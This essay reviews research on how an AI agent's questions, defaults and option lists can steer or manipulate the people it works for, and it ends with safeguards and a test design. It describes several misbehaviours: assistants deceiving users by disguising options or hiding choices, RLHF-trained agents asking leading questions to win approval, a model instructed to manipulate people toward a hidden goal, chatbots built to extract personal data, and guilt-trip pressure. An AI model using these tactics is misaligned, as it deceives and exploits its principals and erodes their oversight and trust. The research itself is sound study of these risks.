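The preselected option is the hardest case. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation forms, where far more people register if donation is the default, partly because changing a default takes effort. Few people notice how the default affects them, even though everyone can see it. A "recommended" label can also be useful advice. If the agent recommends sparing the audit logs because deletion is irreversible, it should give that reason so the principal can disagree with it.

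Neither definition fits a simple request for data the task doesn't require very well. An agent that asks for a date of birth without giving a reason hasn't misrepresented anything or exploited a bias. The value of information is a better test. If the answer to a question has no value for the task, the question must serve some other purpose.

Definitions that require manipulation to be covert also have trouble with open pressure. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) gives the example of guilt trips. An agent might write, "I've spent three hours on this clean-up, and you want to leave it half done?" The principal can see what the agent is doing and may still give in. Akbulut and colleagues' definition handles this better because it doesn't require the influence to be hidden.

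It is also difficult to decide whose aim a question serves when nobody planned the influence. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring an AI system's intention from the intentions of its designers, its users or the product, or from its foreseeable effects. For questions, foreseeable effects are the most practical basis. A developer who rewards an agent for freeing disk space could have foreseen that it would learn to word its requests for permission in whatever way gets them approved, even if the developer never wanted it to mislead anyone and no plan to mislead can be found inside the model.

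### Changing only the question

Instead of improving a system's model of how people choose, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change people's answers to fit the model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a system on people's ratings or comparisons.)

In one study, participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. Suppose the destination is ten moves away. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, for a score of −2. Path B goes three moves in the right direction, for a score of −3. Path A has earned more so far, but the best possible final score is 35 after path A and 40 after path B. A participant will therefore choose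 A if they judge by points earned so far, and B if they judge by the quality of the decisions.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one standard or the other. The table shows whether people's answers then fitted the intended standard better than a control group's did.

| Intervention | People per group | Judging by points earned | Judging by quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
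| Show each path's score on the intended standard | 39 to 43 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Teach people to use the standard | 10 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Teach it in one game, then ask about another | 10 | Significant shift | No shift |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small but significant shift | Slight shift, not significant |

In the last experiment, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The decision-making question produced no significant result, but with nine people per group, the experiment could have missed an effect.

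A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that move the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had earned. The question didn't move answers significantly towards that standard, but it did move them significantly towards judging paths by the quality of the decisions. So researchers may not be able to predict what a wording will do, even when they choose it carefully.

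These experiments show that wording can change answers, but not that it changes what people want. The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules first, so the goal stayed the same. Two of the reworded questions also ask about something other than the person's preferences, so people can properly answer them differently.

The influence also helped the system learn. In the game without tunnels, systems that learned from the reworded questions found near-optimal routes more often than systems that learned from the neutral question. Participants didn't know why the researchers had chosen the wording, but most would probably have accepted it, since it helped convey the goal they all had. An agent can therefore influence answers without manipulating anyone.

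### Looking for changes after ordinary questions

Agents' questions are rarely designed to push people towards an answer, but they may do so anyway. Li and colleagues saw no sign of this in their study of GATE. For each test item, such as an article or an email address, the share of people who said yes was similar whether they had answered GPT-4's questions or written a description.

The groups were so small that the study could reveal only a large change on a single item. The table shows roughly how large a difference the study had an 80% chance of detecting, assuming about half of people would otherwise say yes and the usual 5% significance threshold.

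| Subject | Wrote a description | Answered GPT-4's questions | Detectable difference on one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles to read | 30 | 92 | 29 percentage points |
| Stealing a loaf of bread | 30 | 91 | 29 percentage points |
| Valid email addresses | 26 | 58 | 33 percentage points |

If the questions raised the share of people who wanted to read one article from 50% to 65%, the study would probably have missed it. A shift in the same direction across all 16 articles would have been easier to detect. The smallest detectable shift would have been about 7 points if each person's answers were unrelated, but real answers are related, so it is higher.

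A more basic problem is that group averages can hide changes in individuals. GPT-4 had a different conversation with each person. If its questions made one person keener on health articles and another less keen, the share who said yes would stay the same. The comparison group had also just spent up to five minutes writing about their preferences, which might have shaped those preferences too.

People reported that GATE's questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. New considerations can obviously change a person's answer, and that is usually welcome. The result makes it unlikely that the questions pushed everyone strongly in one direction, but they could easily have had smaller effects, or effects that differed from person to person.

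An agent's questions can also change how people respond to its work. In the experiment on smart locks and group dinners described earlier, people who were asked two questions before seeing a flawed recommendation were more likely to accept it. Nobody intended that effect, and few participants would have wanted it.

### When the assistant shares the person's goal

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant can have reason to mislead someone even when it wants exactly what they want. They study assistance games in which the person and the assistant each see only part of what is going on, and ask when the assistant would do best by reducing what the person can see.

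In one example, a person chooses between two machines in a shared group of computers. Some machines are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs) made by AMD or Intel. The person cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about the brand, but the assistant doesn't know which they prefer. The assistant will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for them. For now, only two CPU machines are available, and the assistant can make one look like a GPU machine.

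Suppose the right brand is worth 1 point today and the right kind of machine is worth 10 points later. If the assistant shows the machines as they are, the person picks the brand they like and the assistant learns nothing about GPUs, so its later choice is right half the time. If it disguises one machine, the person chooses by kind and gets the preferred brand only half the time, but the assistant learns what it needs for the later choice.

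| What happens today | Brand today | Kind of machine later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows both machines as they are | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant disguises one as a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The person says which kind they want | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The disguise lets the assistant question the person without their knowing it. This is better than staying silent, but it is better still for the person to tell the assistant what they want, because the assistant then learns the same thing without spoiling today's choice.

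Emmons and colleagues proved a general version of this. If people simply choose whatever they like best at the moment, then in some games the assistant can't achieve the best result without interfering with what they see. Letting the assistant send messages doesn't solve the problem, because the person has the missing information. When both can send messages, there is always a best plan in which the assistant hides nothing and the person can take everything at face value.

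The proof assumes that sending a message takes no effort. In the example, telling the assistant is only 0.5 points better than the disguise, so if telling it takes more than 0.5 points' worth of effort, there is again an incentive to disguise the machine. The researchers have in mind assistants that make many decisions, where asking about each one would be a nuisance. But saying "I need GPUs" once can settle dozens of later decisions, so telling the assistant should usually be the better option.

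If the person falls for the disguise, they believe something false, which is deception under Akbulut and colleagues' definition even though the assistant wants only what the person wants. Someone might agree in advance to occasional tests of this kind. Without that agreement, a shared goal doesn't justify the deception, particularly when the assistant could have asked directly.

The same paper has an example closer to an agent offering options. A person wants to install one of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which versions work with their other software. If the assistant can't tell them which ones work, it does best by hiding the ones that don't. A person who knows the assistant is doing this learns more from the shorter list than from the full one, but a person who doesn't know may think the hidden versions don't exist. An agent that asks a multiple-choice question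 can prevent this misunderstanding by saying how it chose the options.

Leaving information out can also help people who make mistakes. In another example, one of two settings for a command is better, by either 1 point or 7. A full manual page gives the exact difference, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. In a model like the one in the off-switch game, where people make more mistakes when less is at stake, someone who reads the summary scores 3.93 on average, and someone who reads the full page scores 3.86. So a short question can serve a principal better than a complete one, but the gain here is tiny and depends entirely on the model of how people make mistakes.

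### Agents that gain from the answer

Manipulation is a bigger risk when an agent's reward depends on what people say about it. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues warned that systems trained to win people's approval would probably have an incentive to get it by any means, including manipulation. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues cited 2024 experiments by Williams and others as evidence that training on human feedback teaches language models to mislead people.

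A leading question can win approval that users later regret. Suppose 80% of users approve of an agent's work after it asks a neutral question about the audit logs. After a leading question, 90% approve at first, but a fifth of them regret it a year later when an auditor asks for a record, so only 72% still approve. If developers train the agent on ratings from the day of the task, it will learn to ask the leading question.

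Theoretical work since then suggests that manipulation comes more from the reward than from the agent's ability to influence people. Earlier researchers had shown that an agent trained on human feedback can gain by hiding error messages. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that tries to install a program on a remote machine and fails half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which scores 1 point if the program works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the person does nothing and scores 0. With a log, they run it only when the program works, which scores 0.5 on average. An assistant rewarded for the person's score will therefore turn the log on, even though the log reveals its own failures.

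Developers have also begun to measure manipulation directly. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked with the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal and was instructed either to use manipulative techniques or not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, everyone rated their view again and could act on it, including by committing money.

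When instructed to, the model used manipulative techniques and changed what people believed and did. The effects differed between subjects and countries. How often it used these techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed, so a developer can't measure the effect of leading questions by counting them in transcripts. Some of the measured change came from honest persuasion rather than manipulation. The model was also trying to win people over to a hidden goal, so these conversations are a poor guide to ordinary clarifying questions.

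### Questions that collect personal data

An agent can also question people to learn things that are useful to someone else. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots built on three open language models. Some chatbots were ordinary. Others asked for personal information directly, asked after first doing something useful, or asked while offering sympathy and stories about other people. Participants could talk about anything. The researchers told them beforehand only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot, and explained its real purpose afterwards.

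| Style | Personal data disclosed | How people saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | Low risk |
| Direct | Most | Asked for too much, with little justification |
| Useful first | About as much as direct | Much the same as direct |
| Sympathetic | Less than direct, much more than ordinary | As trustworthy as the ordinary chatbot |

In one study, over 90% of people disclosed something to chatbots designed to collect data, but only 24% disclosed anything on a voluntary form that promised a more personal conversation in return. Conversation seems to lower people's guard, or at least to make refusing more awkward. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income.

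The direct chatbots collected more information than the sympathetic ones, but some of it was false. The researchers confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or useful-first chatbot and four to a sympathetic one. The difference in true information was therefore probably smaller than the difference in total information.

People who noticed that a chatbot was asking for too much could protect themselves by lying, and many did. The sympathetic chatbots largely removed that protection. People thought these chatbots' questions were about as relevant and justified as the ordinary chatbot's, so a question seeming reasonable to a principal is weak evidence that it is. The participants were paid volunteers who may have felt obliged to answer, so the disclosure rates are a poor estimate of how much people would disclose in everyday use. The differences between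 styles should be more reliable, because the researchers assigned the styles at random.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is neutral wording, such as "Should I delete the audit logs or keep them?", which asks without favoring either option. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that changing a few words was enough to change some answers, but also that a pointed question can be more informative than a neutral one. An agent that needs to know about one aspect of a decision should ask about it openly and avoid treating the answer as the principal's overall preference. If it has to list options, it can vary their order and leave all of them unselected.

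Open-ended questions let people reject the options an agent has thought of. They worked well for recommending articles in GATE. When the agent had considered only deleting or keeping the logs, an open-ended question would have let the principal say "Move the logs to cheaper storage." But open-ended questions take more effort to answer, and they can still contain an assumption, as in "Why don't you need the audit logs any more?"

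*Should We Tailor the Talk?* (Kostric, Balog and Gadiraju, 2025) compared two styles of questioning. Thirty computer science students looked for research papers with an assistant's help, half of them on physics topics they knew little about. In the faster style, the assistant made frequent suggestions with buttons to click. In the slower style, it explained terms, asked fewer questions, and kept them open or used them to confirm what the student wanted. Students who knew the subject preferred the faster style, and those who didn't preferred the slower one. The slower style led to better selections, particularly among students who knew little about the topic.

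This suggests that frequent suggestions are riskiest for people who can't judge them, who are also the people a leading question would harm most. The evidence is indirect, because the styles also differed in speed and politeness, and Kostric and colleagues measured the quality of the selections without testing whether the suggestions had changed anyone's preferences. Letting students switch styles improved results further, and developers could easily offer that option.

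An agent can also give a reason for each question. Merker and colleagues found that explanations made a robot's questions easier to answer and more useful. A reason also lets the principal notice when a question has nothing to do with the task. But Zhan and colleagues' sympathetic chatbots show that people can find a request justified when it isn't, so the principal should be able to check the reason. For example, the principal can check "I'm asking because this command also deletes three years of sign-in records", but "I'm asking so that I can help you better" is too general to check and would fit any question.

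Limiting what an agent stores reduces what anyone can gain from needless questions. With the principal's permission, an agent could keep the answers it will need for later tasks and delete the rest of the conversation. The limits should also cover what the agent infers, because research cited by Li and colleagues found that small amounts of information about people were enough to predict much more about them. The case for this safeguard rests mainly on that reasoning, since the experiments with data-collecting chatbots didn't test it. A developer who wants the data could also set loose limits, so someone else has to be able to check them.

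### Testing whether ordinary questions shift preferences

GATE's check could be much more sensitive if researchers controlled the direction of the influence. Suppose an agent helps people choose between two products and asks an ordinary clarifying question that uses one of them, picked at random, as an example. If people later choose the mentioned product more often than the other, the question has shifted their choices. The individual changes no longer cancel out, because the researchers know which way each person might have moved.

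The researchers would need about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between the two, and about 1,570 per version to detect a difference of 5 points. The developer of a popular assistant could easily recruit that many volunteers.

A third group should read the same facts about both products without answering any questions. If the facts alone change people's choices as much as the question did, the question probably worked by informing them. The researchers should also repeat the measurement a week later. A preference that ends with the conversation matters less, unless the agent has already acted on it.

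Finally, they should tell people about the coin toss and let them choose again. People who keep the product because the question drew attention to a feature they care about have learned something, but those who switch back have rejected the influence once they understood it. If many people switched back, ordinary clarifying questions would be steering people in a way they don't accept, even though nobody designed the questions to.
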